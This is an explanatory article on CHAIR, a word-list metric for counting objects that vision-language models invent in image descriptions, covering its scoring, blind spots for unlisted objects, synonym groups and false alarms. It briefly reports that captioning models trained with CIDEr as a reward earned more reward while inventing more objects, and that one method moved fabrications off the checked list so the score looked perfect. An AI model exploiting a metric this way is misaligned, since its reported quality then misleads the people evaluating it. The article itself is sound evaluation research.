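# Blind spots of vocabulary-matching metrics for fabricated content

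## How does a vocabulary-matching metric decide that something is fabricated?

A fabrication (most researchers say hallucination) is content in a model's output that its input does not support. For example, a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and writes text, fabricates if it mentions a sink when describing a photograph of a kitchen without one. Checking descriptions by eye is slow, so researchers have built automatic metrics. A vocabulary-matching metric looks for words from a fixed list in the output and checks each one it finds against a record of what the input contains.

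The best-known vocabulary-matching metric is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). Its list covers the 80 object categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with object outlines and captions made by people. CHAIR is still a standard score. *Beyond Logits*, a November 2026 paper on reducing fabrication, reports CHAIR scores, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the metric as a measure of robustness and explainability.

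### Why the older caption scores did not settle it

Before CHAIR, the usual automatic metrics scored a machine's caption by its similarity to captions people had written for the same image. COCO suits this because each image comes with five human captions, as *SPICE* (2016) notes. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes a public server that scored submissions this way, using BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr.

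Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, built the last of these on consensus: a good caption resembles what people in general wrote about the image. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out the formula, which with its usual settings comes to

$$\text{CIDEr}(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

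Here *c* is the machine's caption, *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the human captions, and *g*ⁿ turns a caption into a list of weights, one for every run of *n* words. Runs that appear in the captions of fewer images get more weight. The fraction is the cosine between two such lists, so it rises as the two captions share more of their heavier runs. METEOR and SPICE instead balance how much of the caption matches the references against how much of the references the caption covers. METEOR compares words, while SPICE compares small statements about objects, their properties and their relations.

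All of these scores penalize wrong words, but none of them checks the image, and a caption with enough matching words can still score well. Rohrbach and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a woman on the phone. A captioning model named Neural Baby Talk generated a caption saying she was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although there was no bench. Another model, TopDown, generated one saying only that a woman was talking on a cell phone. CIDEr gave the caption with the invented bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54. SPICE ranked them the same way, 0.22 to 0.13. METEOR ranked the correct caption higher, but only by 0.26 to 0.23. The caption with the bench probably scored well because it is longer, so it has more runs of words that can match a human's caption, and the wrong noun affects only the runs that contain it.

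Because a single photograph proves little, Rohrbach and colleagues also correlated the three scores with the absence of fabricated objects, caption by caption, for three models. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.32, so a high score is only weak evidence that a caption contains no fabricated objects.

### From a caption to a score

CHAIR replaces resemblance with a lookup. Rohrbach and colleagues published the program together with its word list, so anyone can follow the steps exactly.

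The program first puts the caption in lower case, splits it into words and makes each word singular. It then joins two-word names from a short list, so that "hot dog" counts as a hot dog and not as a dog. The list also includes "train track", which is not one of the 80 categories, so that "train" doesn't count when a caption mentions only the rails.

Several rules correct particular mistakes. "Baby" is listed among the words for a person, so "baby bird" would count as mentioning a person if the program didn't change it to "bird". It likewise changes "passenger jet" to "jet". "Seat" is listed as a synonym for chair, so the program changes "toilet seat" to "toilet", and it drops "seat" if "toilet" also appears anywhere in the caption. Another rule changes "wine glas" to "wine glass", evidently to repair what the singular-making step does to "glass". Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*,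 consider this hand-tuning a drawback of the method because every new list of objects needs its own rules.

The program keeps the remaining words and joined pairs that appear in its synonym list and discards the rest. The list has 80 lines, each a group of synonyms for one COCO category. Some lines hold a single word, such as "zebra" or "fork", while the line for "person" holds more than sixty, including "player", "bride", "doctor" and "thief". The program replaces each word it kept with the name of its group, so "puppy" becomes "dog" and "goose" becomes "bird".

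The other half of the lookup is the reference record, the set of objects that count as present. It includes every label from COCO's annotators, who outlined the objects in each image and assigned each outline one of the 80 categories. The program also processes the human captions the same way as the machine's caption and adds any categories it finds to the record.

The metric needs both the object outlines and the human captions. COCO's annotators outlined objects in the category "dining table", but people who write captions also say "table" about coffee tables and side tables, and the synonym list maps every "table" to "dining table". With the outlines alone, the metric would count a correctly mentioned coffee table as an invented dining table. If one of the human captions mentions the table, the metric adds the category to the image's record and counts the model's mention as correct. The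 captions alone are not enough either, because people leave out much of what is in a scene. Rohrbach and colleagues tried each source separately and got higher fabrication rates both times, and the excess came from correct mentions that were counted as fabrications.

The comparison itself is simple. If a mention's category is missing from the record, the program counts the mention as fabricated. Two ratios summarise the result:

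$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{listed-object mentions that name an absent object}}{\text{all listed-object mentions}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one such mention}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIRi is the share of listed mentions that are wrong, so 1 minus CHAIRi is the share of listed mentions that are right, or precision. Many papers add object recall, the share of objects in the reference record that the output mentions. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) combines the two using their harmonic mean, although its precision counts mentions and its recall counts categories.

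Suppose a photograph shows two men at a picnic table with hot dogs, a bottle and a sleeping dog. The outlines cover everything except the table, which one of the human captions mentions, so the record lists person, hot dog, bottle, dog and dining table. A model writes, "Two men eat hot dogs at a picnic table while a puppy naps beside a cooler and a red umbrella." The photograph contains neither a cooler nor an umbrella.

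| Words in the caption | Category | In the record? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| men | person | yes | correct |
| hot dogs | hot dog | yes | correct |
| table | dining table | yes | correct |
| puppy | dog | yes | correct |
| cooler | none | not checked | not counted |
| umbrella | umbrella | no | fabricated |

The caption has five listed mentions, one of them fabricated, so its CHAIRi is 1/5. It also adds one to the number of captions with a fabrication. Recall is 4/5 because the model left out the bottle. The 2018 bench caption has three listed mentions (woman, cell phone and bench), one of them wrong, so its CHAIRi is the 0.33 that Rohrbach and colleagues report.

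The published program scores a whole test set by dividing the number of fabricated mentions in all captions by the total number of mentions. Kaul and colleagues describe the usual figure as an average over images, which can differ a good deal. If one caption has one fabricated mention out of two and another has one out of ten, pooling them gives 2/12, about 17%, while averaging the two captions' rates gives 30%.

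### What the metric showed in 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on the captioning systems then in use, which wrote a single sentence of about nine words. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard COCO test images named an object on CHAIR's list that was absent from the image. Neural Baby Talk, whose caption had included the nonexistent bench, had the lowest rate, which shows why a system shouldn't be judged by one caption. Rates mostly rose when the test images showed combinations of objects that had not occurred together in training. TopDown's rate, for example, rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

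The more awkward result concerned training. Developers first taught these models to predict the next word of human captions. A popular second stage then used reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward. For five of the models Rohrbach and colleagues could compare the versions with and without that second stage (CIDEr here is on a scale multiplied by 100):

| Model | CIDEr, without | CIDEr, with | CHAIRs, without | CHAIRs, with |
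|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose in all five cases, and the share of captions with a fabricated object rose in three of them, most of all for TopDown. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises invented objects too lightly, so a model can earn reward while inventing more of them. Results from another model, trained to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, are consistent with this. Its CIDEr score fell from 100.4 to 79.3, but its fabrication rate also fell, from 10.7% to 8.2%, and human evaluators had found its sentences about as good as before.

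In nearly every model, the most commonly fabricated object was a dining table, often after words like "sitting" or "on top of". Fabricated objects came late in the sentence, at the sixth word on average. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the errors with the output of two predictors, one given only the preceding words and the other only the image. In the models that fabricated most, the errors were more like the word predictor's output, so those models were completing familiar phrases to a greater degree.

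Rohrbach and colleagues also tested whether CHAIR tracks human judgments of caption quality. They asked crowd workers to rate captions from five models for 500 test images, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Three workers rated the captions for each image. The researchers then correlated the average ratings with CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE scores, alone and with 1 minus CHAIRs added. Adding it raised the correlation from 0.282 to 0.321 for CIDEr, from 0.269 to 0.299 for METEOR and from 0.248 to 0.277 for SPICE.

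All three gains are in the right direction, which is decent evidence that CHAIR carries information the older scores lack. But the gains are small and start from a low base. The researchers computed each correlation from only five captions per image, then averaged over the images. The workers also rated how much they liked each caption, not whether it was true. The results support using CHAIR alongside other scores, but the researchers did not test how many fabrications it catches.

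### How researchers use it in 2026

The program has changed little, but the captions have changed a great deal because researchers now ask a vision-language model for a full description and get a paragraph. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses a typical set-up, with 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set, the prompt "Please describe this image in detail.", a limit of 512 tokens (the word pieces a model writes in) and the original synonym list. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also draws 500 images and calls this a common setting.

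However, the number of images and the caption length limit vary between papers. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, use 500 images and stop the model at 140 tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, use 1,000 images and allow 512 tokens. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages over three random draws of 500 images, which is sensible because a single caption in a set of 500 moves CHAIRs by 0.2 points.

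LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is still commonly used for comparison. Without any correction, it scores a CHAIRs of 47.8% and a CHAIRi of 13.0% in Jana and colleagues' test, and 48.8% and 13.4% in Zhang and colleagues' test. The scores are close despite the different length limits, probably because the descriptions average about 99 tokens and so mostly end before either limit. The choice of limit would matter more with a wordier model.

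About half of all captions now contain a fabricated object, compared with 17.7% for the worst model of 2018, but most of the increase comes from longer captions. CHAIRi, the rate per mention, is only slightly above the 2018 maximum of 12.9%. A longer text has more chances to contain at least one error. If every listed mention had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a caption with two mentions would have a 12% chance of containing an error, and one with ten mentions would have a 46% chance. CHAIRs figures are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length.

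*SARGO* (2026) scores small versions of two newer models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on Object HalBench, a related test that reports its own CHAIR figure. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), Object HalBench covers only the same 80 categories as the 2018 list.

People keep using the metric partly out of habit, but it is also cheap and repeatable. Matching words against a list needs no second model, and the same captions always get the same score. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) scores 4,946 COCO images with CHAIR and leaves out every test that needs a paid language model as judge, so that others can reproduce its results. Companies revise or withdraw such judges, which may make it impossible to reproduce a score from last year.

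CHAIR also records each flagged word and its position in the caption, so researchers can study fabrication one word at a time. Jana and colleagues grouped about 3,000 object words by how strongly LLaVA-1.5 was attending to the image as it produced them. CHAIR counted 28% of the words as fabricated in the group with the least attention, compared with roughly 9% to 12% in the groups with more.

In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CHAIR's labels on 5,000 images to test seven methods that try to detect a fabricated word from a model's internal signals or output probabilities. For one version of LLaVA-1.5, the word's position in the caption predicted fabrication about as well as the best method, scoring 83.2 against 83.4 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100. This comparison requires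 a label for each word, which a score for the whole caption doesn't provide. The study's random-guess baseline also gives the share of words CHAIR flagged, because a random detector's precision equals that share. Counting only the first mention of each object word, it ranged from 15% for Gemma-4-E4B, a recent small model, to 26% for the older InstructBLIP.

### Misses and false alarms

Findings like these are only as reliable as the metric's labels, which can be wrong in two ways. The metric can fail to count a fabrication (a miss), or it can count a correct or harmless mention as a fabrication (a false alarm).

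The metric misses the cooler in the worked example. *ALOHa* (2024), which proposes a replacement for CHAIR, gives a real example of a caption with an invented "baseball player" and an invented "bat", neither of which CHAIR catches. The published word list explains why. It counts "player" as a person, so the word passes whenever the record includes any person, and it contains "baseball bat" but not "bat" alone.

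A description from Kaul and colleagues gives an example of a false alarm. A model described a fruit shop and added that the display made an inviting sight for shoppers, without claiming that any shoppers were in the picture. "Shopper" is on the list as a word for a person and the record had no person, so CHAIR counted one as fabricated. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with "orange", which the program takes for the fruit even though captions often mean the colour.

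Kaul and colleagues also estimated that CHAIR's verdicts are wrong about 8.8% of the time. They checked 165 descriptions from 11 models by hand, oversampling cases where CHAIR and their own metric disagreed, and then reweighted the results. That error rate is tolerable for many purposes, but the check covered only the 80 COCO categories, so an invented object outside them, such as a cooler, could not have affected it.

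False alarms are also easier to find than unlisted inventions. The program flags the word behind each false alarm, so a researcher can check it against the picture and strike it out, much as Chen and colleagues removed "orange" from their main results. Unlisted inventions are missing from the program's output and count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of CHAIRi. To find them, someone has to compare the whole description with the photograph, which the metric was supposed to make unnecessary.

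## What happens when the invented object is not on the list?

An invented object that is not on the list does not affect a model's CHAIR scores. Like the cooler in the worked example, it appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of CHAIRi, and it does not make the caption count as faulty under CHAIRs.

The metric also ignores unlisted objects that really are in the picture. If "lamp" is not on the list and a room contains one, a model earns no credit for mentioning it, and its object recall doesn't fall if it leaves the lamp out. A caption that mentions a real lamp therefore gets the same score as one that invents a lamp. Even if all five human captions mentioned the lamp, it would not be added to the record of objects in the image.

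### How far the score can be from the true rate

A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Take all the object mentions in a set of captions and let *w* be the share whose words are on the list. Let *c* be the fabrication rate among listed mentions and *u* the rate among unlisted ones. The overall fabrication rate *h* is then

$$h = wc + (1-w)u$$

CHAIRi estimates only *c*, and it does that well only if the program judges the listed words correctly. It carries no information about *u*, and it doesn't reveal *w*. Subtracting *c* from both sides gives the error that a reader makes by taking CHAIRi for the overall rate:

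$$h - c = (1-w)(u-c)$$

CHAIRi is close to a model's overall rate of invented objects if nearly every object the model mentions is on the list, or if the model invents unlisted objects about as often as listed ones. Otherwise CHAIRi can be much too high or too low. For example, it is too high for a model that rarely invents unlisted objects.

Suppose a model describes a street market and names 12 objects. Five are on the list (a man, a bicycle, a dog, an umbrella and an apple), and all five are real. Of the other seven, an awning, a basket, a crate and a flag are real, but the model made up an accordion, a fountain and a statue. CHAIRi counts only the objects on the list, so it is 0/5, a perfect score, even though the true rate is 3/12, or 25%.

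Usually nobody knows *u*, and then the score only limits the overall rate to a range. If 40% of mentions are on the list and 5% of those are wrong, the listed part contributes 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 percentage points. The unlisted part can contribute between 0 and 60 points, so the true rate can be between 2% and 62%. The top of that range is unrealistic because it requires every unlisted object to be invented. But even if *u* is known to be no more than 20%, the range is 2% to 14%.

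This uncertainty also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each make 40% of their object mentions from the list. The first fabricates 5% of its listed objects and 15% of its unlisted ones, while the second fabricates 8% and 5%. The first has the better CHAIRi, 5% against 8%, but a higher overall fabrication rate, 11% against 6.2%.

Leaving false alarms aside, CHAIRs can underestimate the share of captions that contain a fabrication but can't overestimate it. It counts only captions with a listed fabrication, so it misses those whose invented objects are all unlisted.

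The extreme case is a caption that names no listed object, such as "A violinist performs beside a marble fountain." The program published by Rohrbach and colleagues gives it 0 on both measures, whether or not the photograph contains a violinist. The caption still counts in the denominator of CHAIRs. If 40 of 80 captions contain a listed fabrication, CHAIRs is 50%, and adding 20 captions like this one lowers it to 40%. The pooled CHAIRi doesn't change, because the new captions add no listed mentions. An average of the captions' separate rates would fall, because each new caption counts as a zero. If no caption in the set names a listed object, the program stops with a division-by-zero error.

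Such captions should be rare for COCO's own photographs, where the categories fit the pictures fairly well. They are a bigger concern when someone applies the same word list to other kinds of images.

### Published captions, checked against the list

*Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the captioning model BLIP-2 names scissors, a pencil, a spool, thread and a mat. Only "scissors" is on CHAIR's list, so if the scissors are real, the caption gets a perfect score whether or not the other four objects are in the image. The share of invented objects could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

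Another of their examples does contain an invented object. The picture shows a child playing the drums, but the caption describes a man playing the guitar. "Guitar" isn't on the list, and CHAIR accepts "man" because the child is already recorded as a person. CHAIR therefore reports no error, even though the caption misidentifies both the musician and the instrument.

*ALOHa* adds several cases involving ordinary objects from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs outside COCO. CHAIR detects no fabrication in a caption with an invented nun and invented bread, and it misses an invented bridge in another. A third caption contains four fabrications, including an "electric guitar" where the picture shows an acoustic one, but CHAIR detects only an invented chair.

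A longer example comes from Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*. They show a description that InstructBLIP wrote for a COCO photograph of a skier in a red jacket, and they mark four fabrications in it. Anyone can look these up in the published synonym list:

| Marked as fabricated | On the list? | What the program does |
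|---|---|---|
| snowboarder | yes, as a word for a person | counts it as correct, because the skier is a person |
| group of spectators | no | ignores it |
| snow-covered trees | no | ignores it |
| chairlift | no ("chair" matches only as a separate word) | ignores it |

So CHAIR registers none of the four. The description still doesn't get a perfect score, because it also says that the skier passes a series of orange flags. Nguyen and colleagues don't mark the flags as invented, but "orange" is on the list as a fruit. The description has four listed mentions: "skier", "orange", "snowboarder" and "skiers". If the record contains a person and no fruit, the program counts the orange as invented and reports a CHAIRi of 1/4. It also correctly counts the description as faulty under CHAIRs, but because of the orange rather than the four it missed.

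Nguyen and colleagues print a second description of the same photograph, from a version of InstructBLIP that they had trained to fabricate less. In it, the skier is alone on the slope, and all four inventions are gone. Its listed words are "person", "skier" and "people", so its CHAIRi is 0. The text did improve, but CHAIRi fell from 1/4 to 0 only because the new description doesn't mention the orange flags. Removing the four inventions didn't affect the score.

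One caption can't show how often this happens, and Nguyen and colleagues' overall results come from a whole test set. For some experiments, they build the record with object detectors that recognise only the 80 COCO categories, and they warn that invented objects outside those categories may go undetected.

### A test with planted fabrications

A researcher needs captions with known fabrications to measure how many a metric misses. One way to make them is to swap one object for another in a correct caption. *ALOHa* reports results on two sets of captions made this way, one limited to COCO's objects and one that includes others.

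The first set, FOIL (2017), takes captions of COCO photographs and replaces one object with another, for example a bus with a car. Both objects come from COCO's categories, and people chose the pairs by hand to be close in meaning but different in appearance.

The ALOHa researchers built the second set, nocaps-FOIL, from nocaps, a dataset of captioned photographs from the OpenImages collection, which has 600 object classes. For each photograph, they took one human caption and found the words that matched a class or a close relative of one. They picked one of these words at random and replaced it with the class ranked tenth by similarity of meaning, because the nearest class was often just a synonym. After a grammar checker removed the captions that no longer read properly, 2,500 photographs remained, each with an original and an altered caption.

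The team used two measures. Localisation accuracy is the share of altered captions in which the metric identifies the object that doesn't belong. Average precision reflects how well the metric separates altered captions from originals, and guessing scores 50 because half the captions are altered. The table also includes CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore, which use a neural network to rate how well a whole caption fits an image. They use no word list, but they can't identify a particular object, so localisation accuracy doesn't apply to them.

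| Metric | FOIL: localisation | FOIL: average precision | nocaps-FOIL: localisation | nocaps-FOIL: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | 79.00 | 92.50 | 14.42 | 58.33 |
| ALOHa | 40.00 | 61.35 | 45.17 | 69.52 |
| CLIPScore | n/a | 76.44 | n/a | 73.48 |
| RefCLIPScore | n/a | 80.64 | n/a | 81.31 |
| Guessing | n/a | 50.00 | n/a | 50.00 |

CHAIR goes from the best metric on the first set to the worst on the second. *ALOHa* says that CHAIR can't detect any fabrications on nocaps-FOIL, but its results table shows that CHAIR still locates about one in seven. If CHAIR raised no false alarms on the original captions, its average precision of 92.50 on the first set would mean that it flagged 85% of the altered captions, and its 58.33 on the second would mean that it flagged about one in six.

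Results from the other metrics suggest that nocaps-FOIL is not simply a harder test. ALOHa, which uses a language model instead of a fixed list to pick out objects, does somewhat better on nocaps-FOIL than on the first set. RefCLIPScore barely changes and CLIPScore loses about three points. Only CHAIR's score drops sharply, even though the localisation rules favour it. CHAIR succeeds if any word it flags is a real fabrication, while ALOHa has to give the fabricated object its lowest score.

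FOIL is close to a best case for CHAIR because its fabricated objects come from the same 80 categories that CHAIR uses. CHAIR can always recognise the fabricated object, and COCO's annotators have already recorded whether the photograph contains it. In the formula, *w* is 1 for the words being tested. A model describing a photograph can also invent objects outside those categories. A score of 92.50 on FOIL is therefore good evidence that CHAIR can match words to its list, but little evidence of how many of a model's inventions it would catch.

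On nocaps-FOIL, CHAIR's localisation accuracy is 13.47 for photographs of COCO's own objects, 17.55 for photographs of related objects and 12.24 for photographs of objects outside COCO. Accuracy is low even for COCO's own objects, probably because the replacement word can be any of the 600 classes, so the caption for a photograph of a listed object can still include an invented object that is not on the list.

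Unlisted words may not explain the whole drop, however. A computer chose the replacement words in nocaps-FOIL, and some may fall in the same synonym group as the original, such as one kind of bird for another. CHAIR would miss those swaps even though both words are on its list. The published figures are split by photograph, not by inserted word, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

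The test is also harsher than normal use because each altered caption contains only one planted fabrication. A long description from a real model may contain several, and CHAIR flags the caption if any of them is on the list. Its detection rate for whole captions should then be better than one in six, although it would still miss the individual unlisted objects.

### How much of a current description is off the list?

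Finding real values for *w* and *u* in the formula requires checking every object in a description. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, did this for descriptions that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, wrote of 500 images from AMBER, another fabrication test with its own images and fixed list of objects. The figures below therefore describe AMBER's list, not CHAIR's 80 categories, but the principle is the same.

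Wang and Lai had two separate runs of the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 look at each image and judge every noun in the captions. The judges didn't know which version of the system had written a caption. An object counted as fabricated only if both runs judged it absent, and as real only if both judged it present. For the unmodified model, counting each noun once per image, the results were:

| | On AMBER's list | Not on the list | All |
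|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 2,778 | 2,972 | 5,750 |
| Fabricated objects | 159 | 153 | 312 |
| Fabrication rate | 5.4% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

About 52% of the objects and 49% of the fabrications are not on the list, so a metric that used the list would miss those fabrications.

The rates are more reassuring. Given only that *w* is 48% and *c* is 5.4%, the overall rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 54%. It is 5.1%, very close to the rate for listed objects alone. In this case the list works like a reasonable sample. It covers only half of the fabrications, but also only half of the objects, so the two omissions roughly cancel out.

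The two runs agreed on 96% of the nouns for which both gave a definite answer, but they used the same model and may share mistakes. The counts also exclude more than 2,000 of the 9,403 image–noun pairs, which the runs marked as unclear or as not naming an object. An object counted as fabricated only if both runs marked it absent, which probably makes the count somewhat low. These limitations should not favour listed over unlisted objects by much, though unlisted ones may well be harder to judge.

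The agreement between the two rates also depends on listed and unlisted objects being treated the same way, and Wang and Lai's own method treats them differently. While the model is writing, the method prompts it to check whether each object is really in the image, then removes the most doubtful mentions and makes the model continue without them. When Wang and Lai applied the method only to words on AMBER's list, the judges found no listed fabrications, but unlisted fabrications rose from 153 to 210, partly because the model replaced some of the blocked objects with unlisted words.

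On these judgments, the method reduced fabrications from 312 to 210, and the overall rate fell from 5.1% to 4.1%. A score confined to the list would fall from 5.4% to 0, which would make it look as if the method had eliminated fabrications. Wang and Lai then extended the check to 21,451 nouns from a dictionary database, and the total dropped to 9, but the model also mentioned 24% fewer real objects than before.

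The share of unlisted objects probably depends a lot on the model. In a smaller trial on 100 AMBER images, with one judge per noun, Wang and Lai compared Qwen3-VL-8B with the older LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per description | 5.6 | 13.6 |
| Fabrications on AMBER's list | 57 | 38 |
| Fabrications not on the list | 18 | 47 |
| All fabrications | 75 | 85 |
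| Overall fabrication rate | 13.4% | 6.3% |

The newer model invented a third fewer objects than the older one if we count only those on the list, but slightly more if we count them all. More than half of its fabrications were off the list, compared with just under a quarter of the older model's. The newer model is still much more reliable per object, because it names more than twice as many objects. With only 100 images, the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

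Wang and Lai didn't have unlisted words judged for COCO, so their figures don't give *w* for CHAIR itself, but their COCO results contain a clue. Both models described the same 500 photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B in about 92 words per photograph and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B in about 318. Counting each category once per image, CHAIR found 1,663 listed objects in LLaVA's descriptions and 1,652 in Qwen's, about 3.3 per photograph for both. Some of Qwen's extra text must be about colours, positions and atmosphere, but any additional kinds of object in it are almost entirely ones that CHAIR doesn't check.

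### Why not lengthen the list?

The obvious remedy is to add the missing words to the list. Ben-Kish and colleagues point out that it lacks "shoe" and "guitar", which are very common words, but there would be a great many others to add. Their test set, OpenCHAIR, has about 5,000 images, roughly as many as COCO's usual test set, and covers around 2,400 types of object. Of those types, 53% appear at most three times and 22% appear only once. These percentages probably exaggerate how often rare objects come up in everyday descriptions, because Ben-Kish and colleagues had a language model write captions with deliberately varied objects. Still, a list that covers the common objects will leave out many rare ones.

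A longer list would also need a fuller record of what each photograph contains. COCO's annotators never outlined guitars, so if someone added "guitar" to CHAIR's list, the only record of real guitars would be the human captions, which Rohrbach and colleagues found too incomplete to use alone. CHAIR would catch some invented guitars, but it would also flag some real ones as invented unless annotators labelled the guitars in the photographs.

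## What does word matching get wrong about objects that are on the list?

CHAIR can also be wrong about objects that are on its list, because it compares categories with a record of the photograph's contents, not with the photograph itself. It can miss a false statement if the category is broader than the word, and flag a true one if the word has a second meaning or the record is incomplete.

### Different things in one group

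Ben-Kish and colleagues show a photograph of a goose that a captioning model described as a duck. Both words belong to the bird group, so CHAIR counts the mention as correct. CHAIR also accepts the description of the drumming child as a man, because "child" and "man" share a group.

The bird group in the list that Rohrbach and colleagues published has 59 words, so a model could call an ostrich a hummingbird without affecting its score. Other groups allow similar mistakes:

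| Category | Also in the group | A mistake that passes |
|---|---|---|
| sheep | goat, ram, lamb | calling a sheep a goat |
| bear | panda | calling a brown bear a panda |
| boat | canoe, ferry, battleship | calling a canoe a battleship |
| traffic light | street light | calling a traffic light a street light |
| donut | bagel | calling a donut a bagel |
| handbag | wallet, briefcase | calling a briefcase a wallet |

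CHAIR's person group is worrying because it treats "thief", "trespasser", "offender" and "patient" as synonyms for "person". If a photograph shows a man waiting at a door and a model calls him a trespasser, CHAIR counts the word as correct. CHAIR also misses invented people. If a model describes a groom in a photograph that shows only a bride, CHAIR counts "groom" as correct because the photograph's annotations already include a person.

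The word groups follow COCO's categories, which don't always match how similar things are. If the record lists a briefcase only as a handbag, a caption that calls it a wallet passes, while one that calls it a suitcase fails, although "suitcase" is arguably the closer word.

### Narrower groups have their own problem

Wide groups hide errors, but splitting them would penalise harmless paraphrase and extra precision, because the record is usually too coarse to support narrower groups. COCO's annotators labelled a goose simply as a bird, so if "goose" had its own group, the program could find a goose in the record only if one of the five human captions mentioned it. If all five people wrote "bird", the program would wrongly flag a model's correct "goose" as fabricated.

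No single width for a synonym group avoids both accepting wrong words and rejecting correct ones, because whether a word is correct can depend on which of the two words is more general. If the record lists a goose, "bird" must be right and "duck" is wrong. If the record lists only a bird, "goose" could be right or wrong, and someone has to look at the photograph. A synonym group containing these words accepts the model's word in all three cases, while an exact word match rejects it in all three. A better metric would need to account for which words are more general than others and use a record at least as specific as the model's description.

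Ben-Kish and colleagues' metric, OpenCHAIR, drops the groups and uses a language model to compare each object with the image's caption. This catches more fabrications but also wrongly flags more real objects.

Wide groups can cause false alarms too. COCO has no category for street lights, so the annotators had no reason to outline them. If a model correctly mentions a street light, the program treats it as a traffic light and counts it as fabricated, unless the photograph also has a traffic light or a human caption mentions either kind of light. The program also counts a paper notebook as a laptop, and it does the same with a desktop computer because "computer" is in the laptop group.

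A human caption that mentions the street light prevents the false alarm, but it also adds "traffic light" to the objects recorded for that photograph. A model can then invent a traffic light in its description, and CHAIR will count it as correct.

### Words that don't name an object in the picture

The program doesn't check a word's meaning or its role in the sentence. Chen and colleagues noticed the false alarms for the colour "orange" mainly in descriptions from two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B describes the colours in many images, so it uses the word often. A model that describes colours in more detail can therefore get a worse score.

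Rohrbach and colleagues wrote exceptions for a few such phrases, including "baby bird" and "toilet seat", but many others remain. These are some that follow from the published word list and program:

| Phrase in a description | What the program counts |
|---|---|
| a pitcher of lemonade | a person |
| a turkey sandwich | a bird and a sandwich |
| the bow of a boat | a tie and a boat |
| a flower bed | a bed |
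| a remote beach | a remote control |
| an Apple logo | an apple, because the program removes capital letters |

Each of these is a false alarm only if the record lacks the category matched to the word. A pitcher of lemonade doesn't lower the score if the record includes a person, because the metric counts "pitcher" as a person. But for the same reason, a pitcher that the model invented would also pass.

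Sometimes the word does mean the object, but the sentence doesn't place one in the scene. Chen and colleagues describe an empty park that a model calls a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts the people as fabricated, as it did with the fruit shop's shoppers. Similarly, if a description quotes text on a shirt that mentions a cat, CHAIR checks the record for a cat.

CHAIR also ignores negation. It counts "There are no people on the beach" as a mention of a person, so it marks the sentence as a fabrication when the beach is empty and the sentence is true. If there are people on the beach, CHAIR counts the false sentence as a correct mention. The sentence also raises the model's object recall, because it contains a word for "person", which is in the record.

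Hedged statements are less clear-cut. If a model writes that a blurry shape "may be a dog" and it is a bag, the suggestion is still wrong, though weaker than "a dog", so some penalty seems reasonable. CHAIR penalizes both statements equally, so hedging does not improve a model's score.

All these mistakes can also enter the reference record, because the program processes the human captions in the same way. If one person wrote "an orange truck", the record for that photograph contains the fruit. This prevents a false alarm when the model also mentions the orange truck, but it also means the program misses the error if the model invents an orange on the dashboard. A human caption about a street with no cars adds a car to the record. One caption out of five is enough to add a category, and the program never removes one.

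### Mistakes in the record itself

Even when the program interprets a word correctly, the annotators may have overlooked the object or named it wrongly. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked how often this happens in POPE, a test that asks models whether particular objects are in a photograph. POPE doesn't match words in a description, but its answers come from COCO's annotations, which also make up much of the record CHAIR checks descriptions against.

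POPE's most common version uses 500 COCO photographs. For each one, it asks about three objects that the annotators recorded and three that they didn't. It chooses the unrecorded objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. Two people looked at the photographs again and agreed on an answer to each question:

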